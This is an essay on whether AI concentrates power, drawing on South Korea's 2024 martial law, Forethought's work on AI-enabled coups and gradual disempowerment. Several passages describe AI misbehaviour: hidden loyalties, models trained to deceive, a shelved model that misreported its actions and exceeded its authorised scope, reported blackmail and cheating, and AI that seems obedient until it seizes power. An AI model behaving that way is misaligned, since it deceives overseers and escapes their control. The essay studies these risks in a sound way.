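# Whether advanced technology concentrates power in a few hands, and what strong or weak institutions change

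## What concentration of power and institutional strength mean

Power is concentrated when a small group can decide matters for everyone else and nobody can check or remove that group. The worry is old, but researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently given it a new form. Rulers have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. If machines did the work instead, refusing would do much less to stop a ruler. People disagree about whether this reasoning holds and how much the answer depends on a country's existing courts, legislatures and civil services.

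In a recent case in South Korea, people had to decide whether to obey. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law. Soldiers and police went to the National Assembly, where lawmakers were gathering to vote to end it, as the constitution allows. The Constitutional Court later found that Yoon had told the Army Special Warfare Command to "break down the door and pull out those inside" because the Assembly did not yet have a quorum (translated in The Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*).

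Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, the head of that command, told the Assembly's defence committee a week later that he had asked his field officers whether they should fire warning shots or cut the electricity, and that they said no (The Asia Business Daily, *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*). He did not relay the order. He said he knew this would count as insubordination, but dragging lawmakers out was "clearly illegal" and the soldiers who did it would have to answer for it (OPB, *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment*, 2024). Yoon's defence minister testified that he had wanted *yowon* (commandos) out of the building, not *euiwon* (lawmakers), which Kwak said was false (The Korea Times, 2025).

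Other people stalled or objected. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes a colonel who controlled access to the airspace over Seoul and three times refused to let the army's helicopters through, because nobody would clearly explain their purpose. His refusals delayed them by about 40 minutes. The Assembly passed its resolution at 01:02, a little over two and a half hours after the declaration. In the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers.

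The conduct of the soldiers and police was mixed. Troops did enter the election commission, where they took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system. Financial News (2025) reported the police chief's testimony that he had already decided not to carry out an order to arrest lawmakers, yet the court found that he had ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly, and some members had to climb the fence. Won praises another colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, for holding his troops back on the far side of a bridge. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* recounts that special prosecutors indicted Cho in August 2026 for his part in the insurrection, although an earlier special prosecutor had judged that his response was passive or amounted to refusal. Slowness seems to have helped greatly in saving the vote. The Constitutional Court credited citizens' resistance and the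 passive way in which soldiers and police did their duty.

The formal checks came afterwards. Removing a president takes six votes on the Constitutional Court, and all eight sitting judges voted to remove Yoon, according to Hong's *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*. In February 2026 a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. CBS News reported that the judge found he had tried to establish unchecked power for a "considerable" time. Yoon maintains that the decree was a lawful use of his powers. The ruling on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*.

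### Power and its sources

The helicopters gave the South Korean army the power to reach the Assembly quickly, but its power over the lawmakers depended on soldiers who were willing to drag them out. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, covers both kinds by defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. They adapt the definition from the sociologist Max Weber.

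The difference matters because new technology usually gives people power to do things, which everyone can gain at once, as most people did from electric light. Power over people is closer to a fixed sum, because one person can hardly gain more of it without others losing some of their freedom to refuse. So anyone who argues that a very productive machine will make its owner a ruler has to explain how power to do things turns into power over people.

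The sociologist Michael Mann, in *The Sources of Social Power*, gives a useful map for this. He distinguishes four sources. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and exchange, military power from organised violence, and political power from running the state's administration over a territory. Each can buy some of another:

- Ideological into political: Ayatollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric whose sermons circulated in Iran on cassette tapes, became the country's supreme leader in 1979.
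- Economic into political: Bidzina Ivanishvili, a billionaire with a fortune from Russian banking and metals, founded a party in Georgia in 2012 and was prime minister by that autumn.
- Military into economic: after seizing power in 1988, Myanmar's generals built up a conglomerate with interests in jade, beer and banking.
- Political into ideological: Henry VIII had Parliament declare him head of the English church in 1534, and with that he gained a say over doctrine.

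None of these conversions was automatic, since Khomeini needed crowds and Ivanishvili needed voters. A ruler or would-be ruler depends on a supporting coalition, the people whose cooperation he must keep. According to Stead and Hobbs, a head of state's coalition includes military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, while a company head's includes the board and senior executives. The size of the coalition largely determines how well power scales, meaning how easily someone can extend control over more people, wealth or territory. Scaling is easy when each extension needs few additional willing helpers.

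Returns to scale, a separate idea from economics, describe how output changes with size. They are increasing when doubling the resources more than doubles the output. A software company can have increasing returns and still depend on thousands of engineers who could walk out.

### Who holds power, and over whom

People use "concentration of power" for at least three situations, and they often answer arguments about one with evidence about another. A ruler may escape the checks within his own state, as Yoon tried to do. A private actor may dominate the state, either by growing rich enough to dictate terms or through capture, in which a private group or a single faction controls a public institution and uses it for its own ends. Or one country may dominate the others. The dispute about technology and institutions is mainly about the first two, and dominance between countries is relevant only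 where it changes what happens within a country.

Distinguishing between kinds of power concentration matters because a remedy for one can worsen another. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of government oversight of AI companies. More oversight might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so. The reverse seems just as possible, since a legislature that distrusts the president might, for that reason, leave companies alone.

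Writers also differ on how extreme a concentration of power must be to meet their definitions. 80,000 Hours worries about a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. Stead and Hobbs require that AI lets a few actors severely disempower a majority of people, in an order that sustains itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. A president who escaped the control of courts and elections in one mid-sized country would meet neither standard, though he would hold concentrated power in the ordinary sense. A reader can therefore doubt the global scenario and still take the national one seriously. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that there might be a long path from seizing one institution to deciding everything.

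### Two kinds of institutional strength

"Strong institutions" can mean state capacity, which is a state's ability to tax, gather information, enforce law and control the use of force in its territory. The phrase can also mean constraints on rulers: courts, legislatures, elections, professional norms and a free press, so far as they can stop or remove those in charge. Mann made a similar distinction in the 1980s between a state's "infrastructural" power to carry out decisions across society and its leaders' "despotic" power to act without negotiating with anyone. Countries can have either without the other.

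| | High state capacity | Low state capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong constraints on rulers** | South Korea, 2024–26: the legislature voted down martial law and the courts removed and sentenced the president | Poland-Lithuania, 1717–64: one deputy could break up a session of parliament, and the elected king had little revenue and an army of about 24,000 on paper |
| **Weak constraints on rulers** | South Korea, 1972–79: President Park Chung-hee chose a third of the Assembly and ruled by emergency decree, over a state able to direct industry and watch dissidents | Zaire in the 1980s: no court or assembly could remove Mobutu Sese Seko, and his government could not keep up the roads or reliably pay its soldiers |

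These placings are judgements, and a historian could dispute any of them. Poland's constraints, for example, protected nobles and did nothing for serfs. But the two Korean cells show the same country half a century apart, with a capable state both times. The difference was whether anyone could stop the ruler. Nobody could vote Park out, and his rule ended when a member of his own coalition, the head of his intelligence agency, shot him. Poland had a different problem. Its nobles kept their king weak, and between 1772 and 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves.

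The night in Seoul also shows that some constraints on power come from outside the courts. The colonel who refused the helicopters and the lawyers who objected to the seizure of the servers worked for the state that Yoon was trying to use. They were part of its capacity, but their professional norms also helped constrain him. A government that replaced such people with software that carries out any order might keep or even increase its capacity while losing this unwritten constraint.

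### Where things stand now

Power today is distributed very unequally but is still divided. According to 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and over two billion live in electoral democracies. It also says that no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output and no company for as much as 1 per cent.

The figure for countries needs a small correction. According to the International Monetary Fund's figures from October 2025, the United States produced about $30.6 trillion of a world total of about $117 trillion, or 26 per cent. If output is adjusted for price differences between countries, China has the largest share, at about a fifth, and the claim is correct. The figure for companies holds. 80,000 Hours compares Walmart's revenue of $680 billion with world output of $110 trillion, which gives 0.6 per cent. Amazon has since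 overtaken Walmart, with sales of about $717 billion in 2025, but the share is still about 0.6 per cent. This comparison overstates the companies' share, because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from other firms, which world output does not count twice. Walmart's own contribution is probably below 0.2 per cent.

Shares of output are a poor guide to chokepoints, however, because a company could produce a tiny share of world output and still have something that every government needs. Stead and Hobbs report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the computing capacity used for AI.

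Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about the risks of AI for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. It had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all of them. For each of 24 risks within their own expertise, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to 2030.

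Centralisation of power ranked fourth by average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, but the three risks above it scored 3.49, so the order among them means little. Of all the experts, 23.5 per cent named it among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. On average, the experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and 11 per cent if they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

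The 18 per cent figure covers much more than the chance that some small group will escape all control. The risk the experts assessed included unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality, and a financial loss above $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The ranking is decent evidence that specialists put this risk among the most serious, but the percentages are less reliable.

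### The positions

Some people think advanced technology will let a few people expand their power with hardly any helpers, in the extreme case through AI-enabled coups. Others expect power to stay spread out through diffusion, the passage of knowledge, tools and control from leaders to followers. They expect open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters are public, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter them) to speed this up. There is also disagreement about the state. One view is that a government with enough capacity can tax, regulate or break up any private rival, but critics reply that this capacity is what a would-be ruler would most want to capture. A middle position is that the state's capacity and the constraints on it have to grow together, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the narrow corridor.

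## The view that advanced technology lets a few people scale their power

People who expect technology to concentrate power usually have one of two mechanisms in mind. One is compounding, in which whoever is ahead uses the lead to get further ahead. The other is replacing people, in which machines take over work that a ruler or an owner used to need others to do, and those people lose the chance to refuse. Either could happen alone. A company could pull far ahead of its rivals while still depending on thousands of staff, and a president with an obedient machine army could take over a country with a stagnant economy. But the two would reinforce each other, because compounding mostly gives an actor power to do things, and replacing people removes much of what has stopped such actors from turning it into power over everyone else.

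### How a lead could compound

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out the compounding argument in his December 2025 essay *Balance of power*. If one actor has twice the resources of another and returns to scale are increasing, the larger actor can achieve slightly more than twice as much. A year later it might have 2.02 times the smaller one's resources, and the ratio would keep rising each year until, if nothing interfered, the larger actor held almost everything.

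If the ratio goes from 2 to 2.02 in a year, it has grown by 1 per cent, and at that rate a twofold lead takes about 162 years to become tenfold (1.01 multiplied by itself 162 times is about 5). Few companies or constitutions last that long. At 10 per cent a year, the same change would take about 17 years, which is less time than some rulers spend in office. Whether anyone alive today needs to worry about increasing returns therefore depends on how large the effect is, as well as on whether it exists.

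In Buterin's account, two things have limited how far leaders can scale their power. The first is that large organisations are inefficient, because instructions get garbled on the way down, departments fight each other, and employees look after their own careers. The second is that technology and knowledge spread. Engineers change jobs and take what they know with them, rivals take products apart to see how they work, and poorer countries buy machines that richer ones spent decades developing. These limits seem to have worked quite well so far, since no company accounts for even 1 per cent of world output after more than two centuries of industrial growth.

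AI could weaken both limits on scaling power, the inefficiency of large organisations and the spread of knowledge to competitors. Much of a large organisation's inefficiency comes from the difficulty of getting many people to pursue one aim. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that human experts need years of training and can't be copied, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Thousands of copies of one system might still get in each other's way, but they would have no careers to protect. They also wouldn't resign and join a competitor, which has been one of the main ways knowledge spreads. And customers who rent an AI system over the internet can use it without learning how to build one.

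Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, reach a similar conclusion from the economics of information. Anyone can copy information for almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Whoever pays to produce it can therefore recover the cost only by restricting access, for example through patents or secrecy, or by being large enough to exploit it better than others can. AI makes it much easier to extract value from what other people publish. They argue that this hurts newspapers and independent researchers, while companies with plenty of capital can turn the same material into products. They see "no natural limit" to the concentration that could follow, because every merger between such companies would create a company more powerful than the sum of its parts.

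That last step seems too quick. It assumes away the inefficiency of large organisations, which Buterin thinks is one of the two things that have kept the world plural. Cheap copying ruins the newspaper, but it also hurts the leaders. Vincent and colleagues themselves mention that AI companies try to train their models on the output of a competitor's leading model. If a follower can do this at a small fraction of the original cost, the leader loses some of its advantage. Their argument does establish that AI can weaken small producers even if no company achieves a monopoly.

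### When growth outruns diffusion

A small model helps to show how these forces interact. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose that an actor's resources, R, grow each year at the rate

g = aR^e

where a is a constant and e measures increasing returns. If e is zero, size makes no difference to growth. If e is 0.1, doubling an actor's resources raises its growth rate by about 7 per cent, for example from 10 per cent a year to 10.7. Diffusion helps the follower, whose growth rate gains an extra c times the leader's proportional lead. If c is 3 per cent, a follower facing a 10 per cent lead grows 0.3 percentage points faster than it would have done alone.

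Suppose the leader's proportional lead is x (0.1 when the leader is 10 per cent ahead). While x is small, increasing returns add about e × g × x to the leader's growth rate compared with the follower's, and diffusion adds c × x to the follower's. The lead therefore changes by about (eg − c)x a year. It widens if eg exceeds c, and otherwise shrinks or stays the same. With e at 0.1 and c at 3 per cent, growth must exceed 30 per cent a year for the lead to widen.

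| Growth rate before diffusion | Leader's gain from increasing returns | Follower's gain from diffusion | What happens to a 10 per cent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a year | 0.03 points | 0.3 points | Shrinks |
| 10 per cent a year | 0.10 points | 0.3 points | Shrinks |
| 30 per cent a year | 0.29 points | 0.3 points | Hardly changes |
| 50 per cent a year | 0.48 points | 0.3 points | Widens |

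The rows differ only in the speed of growth; secrecy and organisation are the same in each. The leader's gain is a fraction of overall growth, so it rises when growth speeds up, while the follower keeps catching up at the same pace. Faster progress alone could therefore let the leader extend its lead.

Growth in the model also speeds up by itself, because more resources mean a higher growth rate. Starting from 10 per cent a year, it would reach 30 per cent after about 67 years. By then the lead would have shrunk to about two-fifths of its original size, and from that point it would start to widen. A long period in which followers catch up is therefore weaker evidence about the future than it looks. (It would be a mistake to run the formula for much longer, since after a century it gives infinite growth.)

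The main doubt about this result is whether c would stay the same while g rose. Followers can use AI too, to study the leader's products or to train their own staff. If c rose in proportion to g, whether the lead widened would depend on how strong the increasing returns were, not on how fast progress was. People who disagree about compounding often make different unstated assumptions about this. Some assume a follower can learn as fast as software allows, while others assume it has to build factories, hire people and get a budget through parliament.

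There are some reasons to expect a lag. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything that doesn't speed up with it. They ask the reader to imagine that the technology of the past hundred years arrived on schedule, but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also have fixed timetables. In the United States, a key meeting on authorising the first Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. A month's delay matters little when the leader is improving slowly. If the leader made ten years of progress in one, the same delay would put the follower most of a year further behind.

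MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to bring a century of technological progress in under ten years. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, they say, while the total cognitive labour done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by humans. Once the AI total rivals the human one, the combined total would start to grow at closer to the AI rate. They accept that the speed-up would be uneven, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

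Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a lower estimate. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his earlier suggestion that AI might bring sustained economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. Few economists would go so high, but with the values in the table, even 20 per cent is too slow for the lead to widen. By contrast, fitting a century of 3 per cent growth into a decade would take about 34 per cent a year, which is just above the tipping point. This comparison is rough, because technological progress and economic growth are different things. But it shows that two people who both expect very fast growth could disagree about whether it would concentrate power, and that modest changes to e or c could reverse either answer.

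It may also be better to measure the AI industry than the whole economy. Amodei worries that the leader in AI could gain a "runaway advantage" because each generation of systems can help design the next. In the model's terms, e might be much larger for AI research than for the economy in general, but c is probably larger too, since software is easier to copy than a steelworks. People can measure how quickly AI capabilities spread, and that speed matters more to this argument than any forecast of growth.

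The model also leaves out most of politics. Three followers, each with half the leader's resources, could outweigh it by forming an alliance. A government could tax the leader, break it up or force it to share what it knows. A country that saw a rival pulling away might go to war before the gap became hopeless, or rely on nuclear weapons, which let a much poorer state deter a richer one (though Amodei is not sure this would still work against very powerful AI). Other omitted factors favor the leader, which can deliberately lower c by keeping its methods secret, buying up scarce chips or lobbying for rules that hold back competitors.

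Finally, an even balance of power between leaders might not help the people living under them. Amodei imagines several powers with comparable AI, none able to defeat the others, each repressing its own population. Power would be spread among governments but still concentrated within each country. This could happen only if rulers could control their populations with much less help than they need now.

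### Doing without helpers

Yoon's attempt to stop the vote in Seoul slowed wherever someone had to agree to the next step. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers what would happen if nobody had to agree. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper is about systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as military research, strategy and persuasion, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. According to the paper, this is far beyond the AI of April 2025, when it was written, but many researchers and industry leaders think it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

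This view starts from the premise that even dictators depend on other people, which spreads power around whether or not a constitution does. It holds that established democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. That expectation matters because an officer who might join a coup that looked certain to succeed will usually stay out of one he thinks his colleagues will refuse to join.

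Their first risk factor is that institutions could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. A leader has to keep earning human subordinates' loyalty, which has limits, but might face neither problem with an AI workforce. Forethought does not expect this by default, since there would be pressure to make official systems follow the law, above all in the armed forces. But leaders would have respectable reasons to ask for obedience. The head of state is often the formal commander of the military, and a popular president could say that unelected officials or their software should not second-guess him. A war or another emergency would make it easier to rush systems into service before anyone had settled whom they should obey.

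It is also hard to write down what a good system should do. One could train it to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, but the two can conflict, and authorities can disagree about what the law is. In Seoul, the Assembly needed an answer that night, but the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's removal, so Kwak and his field officers had to judge the order for themselves. Governments may not want a machine that makes such judgements, because it might also refuse a lawful order in a real war.

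A second danger is that AI systems could have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the institution that uses them while actually serving someone else. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary would be an executive at a leading AI company, because such executives have the most control over how the systems are developed. It accepts that, at the time of writing, giving a system hidden loyalties without being noticed would have been very difficult. Researchers had trained models to deceive users about their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to find. Forethought worries that AI may take over much of the work of developing AI, leaving fewer humans who could notice anything odd.

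Hiding a loyalty may not stay easier than finding one, and Forethought acknowledges that detection should improve too. Part of the worry is that an outside auditor would probably have weaker AI than the company it was inspecting, and might not get to see the training data or the model's inner workings. The danger therefore depends a good deal on the size of the leader's advantage. It would be much smaller if several companies were equally capable and a government could check their work.

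The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same AI, different groups could keep each other in check. A small group with much better AI could outmanoeuvre its opponents, even if the state had not yet automated anything important. Access could become exclusive in two ways. The number of leading developers might fall, as training becomes more expensive or a government merges them into a national project. Access within a developer might also narrow to a few executives or officials, because it would be irresponsible to release the most dangerous abilities.

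Anyone who worries about AI safety in general faces a conflict here. Keeping a dangerous system from the public is sensible if the fear is terrorism, but it also leaves a handful of people with something nobody else has. Forethought recommends giving several independent groups access to a system's strongest capabilities, and involving more than one supplier or official in government contracts, military orders and oversight. These measures would help to the extent that the groups are independent.

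The three factors also reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to an excellent political adviser could more easily persuade a government to adopt systems loyal to him, and a company head whose AI staff obeyed only him could more easily hide things from everyone else. The risk could become serious before a country had automated its whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

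This is mainly an argument about what would become possible, and a lot would have to go wrong before a few people could seize power this way. Legislatures would have to pay for autonomous forces without insisting on divided control, and senior officers would have to accept machines that made them unnecessary. The officers would have a strong reason to refuse, because, as Forethought also points out, a ruler who succeeded in a coup could later replace even his closest allies with AI. Their best chance to object would come early, while the ruler still depended on human soldiers. It is hard to know in advance whether they would see this in time or just approve one useful system after another.

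Amodei describes the same fear as too few "fingers on the button", and he ranks the possible culprits. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, since it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Then come democracies that are competitive in AI, followed by undemocratic countries with large data centres and then AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward for the head of one. He puts them last largely because they have the technology but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure that states already have, and much of what they would need to do would be illegal or very suspicious.

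### What citizens lose when the state does not need their work

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes how power could concentrate more slowly than in a coup, and without anyone having to plan it. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people partly because it pays. Educated workers earn more and so pay more tax, and companies that want skilled staff have to offer them good conditions. If AI did the work more cheaply, schools, roads and courts that serve ordinary people would stop bringing in a return. Drago and Laine compare this with oil states, where rulers can neglect the public because their money comes from oil.

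Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two reasons why governments do roughly what people want. One is explicit mechanisms such as voting and public consultation. The other is the state's dependence on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. They suspect that this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people underestimate it because no one has ever seen a state without it. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers became more responsive because they needed resources and soldiers from their subjects. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

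The historical case for this is suggestive but incomplete. The Soviet Union needed engineers and soldiers for decades without allowing them a free election. People can bargain with a state that depends on them, but they still have to organise, and a capable police force can make that very difficult. It is probably more accurate to say that dependence makes responsive government more likely, and that ending it would remove one of several supports.

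Kulveit and colleagues describe what would change in three areas:

- Taxes: if most output came from AI, most revenue would too, and a government would have less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, educated or employed.
- Security: a government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot mistreat the families they come from too badly, and the soldiers can refuse particular orders. AI systems would weaken both limits and would also make unrest easier to predict and prevent.
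- Law: if AI systems drafted and interpreted most legislation, it might become too complicated for people to understand or challenge without AI help, even if judges and parliaments stayed in place.

Governments would have ordinary reasons to replace human administrators and soldiers with AI. A country that kept humans in these jobs might fall behind rivals that switched. AI officials could work around the clock and apply rules more consistently, and they would take no bribes. Rulers would also benefit because AI officials would not build up independent power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Each step might be popular. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime might fall and public services improve, while voters slowly lost the ability to change anything important.

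Amodei agrees with the basic idea. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working without this leverage. He warns that a few very rich people could then gain effective control of government policy through their influence, even though citizens could still vote.

Pensioners are an obvious counterexample. In most rich democracies they do little paid work and receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians work hard to please them because they vote. If votes are enough for pensioners, they might be enough for everyone. The best reply is that pensioners benefit from a system that other people's work keeps in place. A government that cancelled elections today would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers, and this protects retired people's votes as well as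 workers' votes. If nobody's work mattered, votes would still count for as long as the rules held, but a government could change the rules at much less risk.

If this is right, the timing of reforms matters. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI early, before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The same reasoning applies to guaranteed incomes and to legal limits on automated policing, which are easiest to obtain while the state still needs its citizens. A tax can replace lost wages, but it also makes the public dependent on a payment that the government could reduce, and the government dependent on the AI companies that pay the tax.

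The gradual argument has two weaknesses as an account of concentrated power. First, it doesn't show that a few people would end up in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think a great deal of power might pass to AI systems themselves, with executives and ministers relying on machine advice they can't really check. Most people would then lose influence, but no small group would gain much of it. Second, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Yet workers would still have votes and the power to strike when the first large job losses came, and a country in political turmoil might stop building data centres. The argument is strongest if people lose their leverage slowly enough that no single loss provokes resistance.

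### Whether AI workers would obey

The argument about replacing people assumes that AI workers would do as their owners told them, but there is a good deal of evidence that current systems don't always. Amodei, whose company trains such systems, says that developers have seen deception, blackmail and cheating, and that training a model is "more an art than a science". In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's own testing showed more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within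 scope and authorisation".

This should worry a would-be ruler, because he would be relying on systems that might do something he hadn't asked for and then misreport it. A company can withdraw a faulty product, but someone who tries to seize power has only one attempt and can't rehearse it under real conditions. Human conspirators are unreliable too, but people have long experience of judging whether other people are lying.

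The model's faults, however, were different from the disobedience that helped save the vote in Seoul. Kwak refused to pass on an order because he thought it was illegal, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits while trying to finish the job. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks, and that it sometimes reached for outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Jain described how hard it was to balance staying within permitted scope with pushing through obstacles. There is no reason to think an AI soldier with this tendency would protect a parliament, though it might embarrass its commander.

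Those who fear concentrated power can also reply that owners will keep trying to fix AI's disobedience. OpenAI will still use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It plans to look for the root cause of the faults and train the model further by rewarding correct behaviour. Customers and people who worry about accidents both want AI that stays within its instructions. If the work succeeds, the result will be useful to almost everyone, including an owner who wants a workforce that never refuses. So disobedience may be only a temporary obstacle, and such an owner could wait it out.

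Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as Forethought recommends, rather than to obey their owner in everything. An AI workforce that reliably refused might be a stronger check than human officers, who can be frightened or bribed. But technical success in controlling AI wouldn't settle who controls it, because the owner would still have to agree to this limit, or someone else would have to impose it and make sure he didn't remove it later.

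Anyone who plans to seize power with such systems also faces the risk that they might seem obedient during testing but turn out to have aims of their own. Forethought suggests that the coup could succeed at first, until the AI systems took power for themselves. Someone who understood this risk would have a selfish reason to hold back. Obvious faults like those OpenAI found would probably deter a coup attempt, as Forethought also expects, but hidden ones would not. Someone who believed that a rival was about to make the same attempt might also take the risk anyway. The rest of the population would then have lost their power to a ruler who had no reliable way of keeping it.

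## The view that power will stay spread out

Many people doubt that any company or ruler could get far enough ahead to try to concentrate power. They expect rivals to copy the leader's technology within months. They also think organisations take years to put a new technology to full use, which gives everyone else time to respond. Some add an older argument from economics, that no central office can know enough to run a society well.

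### How quickly rivals catch up

Open-weight models provide the clearest evidence. Once a developer has published one, nobody can take it back. The research organisation Epoch AI compares the best open models with the best closed ones, whose parameters stay private, using an index that combines more than 50 tests. In October 2025 the open models were about three months behind on average. Since January 2026 the average lag has been four months, or 8 points on the index.

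Two governments have run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to a model OpenAI had released six months earlier.

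| Measurement | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| General ability of GLM-5.2, CAISI | Mid-2026 | About 6 months |
| Hacking, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

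These tests differ too much to show whether the lag is growing, but there are some reasons to think it is longer than four months. Developers can tune their models to do well on public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that these understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The lag also looks longer when Epoch AI's own figures are read in points rather than months. Epoch AI likens the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

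Even eight months is a short lead by historical standards. The United States had the largest economy and was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't come to rule the world. Anyone who thinks a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive has to explain what the leader could do in that time that the United States couldn't do with a nuclear monopoly.

The lead also passes quickly from one model to the next. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI, 17 models took the top place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. These figures overstate how often the lead passes between companies, because a company can overtake itself. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and held it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. OpenAI was therefore ahead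 for more than six months, but the count records two short leads. Epoch AI also treats any increase in score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

Every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. Several American companies can check one another, but they all answer to one government. If that government took control of them, the rapid turnover among companies would no longer offer much protection.

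### Why adoption may be slow

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is built on the difference between having a capable model and having reorganised an army or an economy around it. They think AI will change a great deal, but over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Factories had electric motors long before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers.

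*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes several stages of technological change, which a review in Jotwell, a journal where legal scholars discuss each other's work, explains with examples. Invention is a new language model. Innovation is a useful product built on it, such as a tool for legal research. Diffusion comes when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers and change how they work. Narayanan's slides on the paper divide diffusion into early adoption and a later adaptation of habits and organisations. A company can speed up invention by buying more computing power, but it can't make hospitals, courts and insurers rewrite their rules any faster. If so, a breakthrough would not suddenly give its owner power over others.

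Radiology is a favourite example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than when he said it. (Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.)

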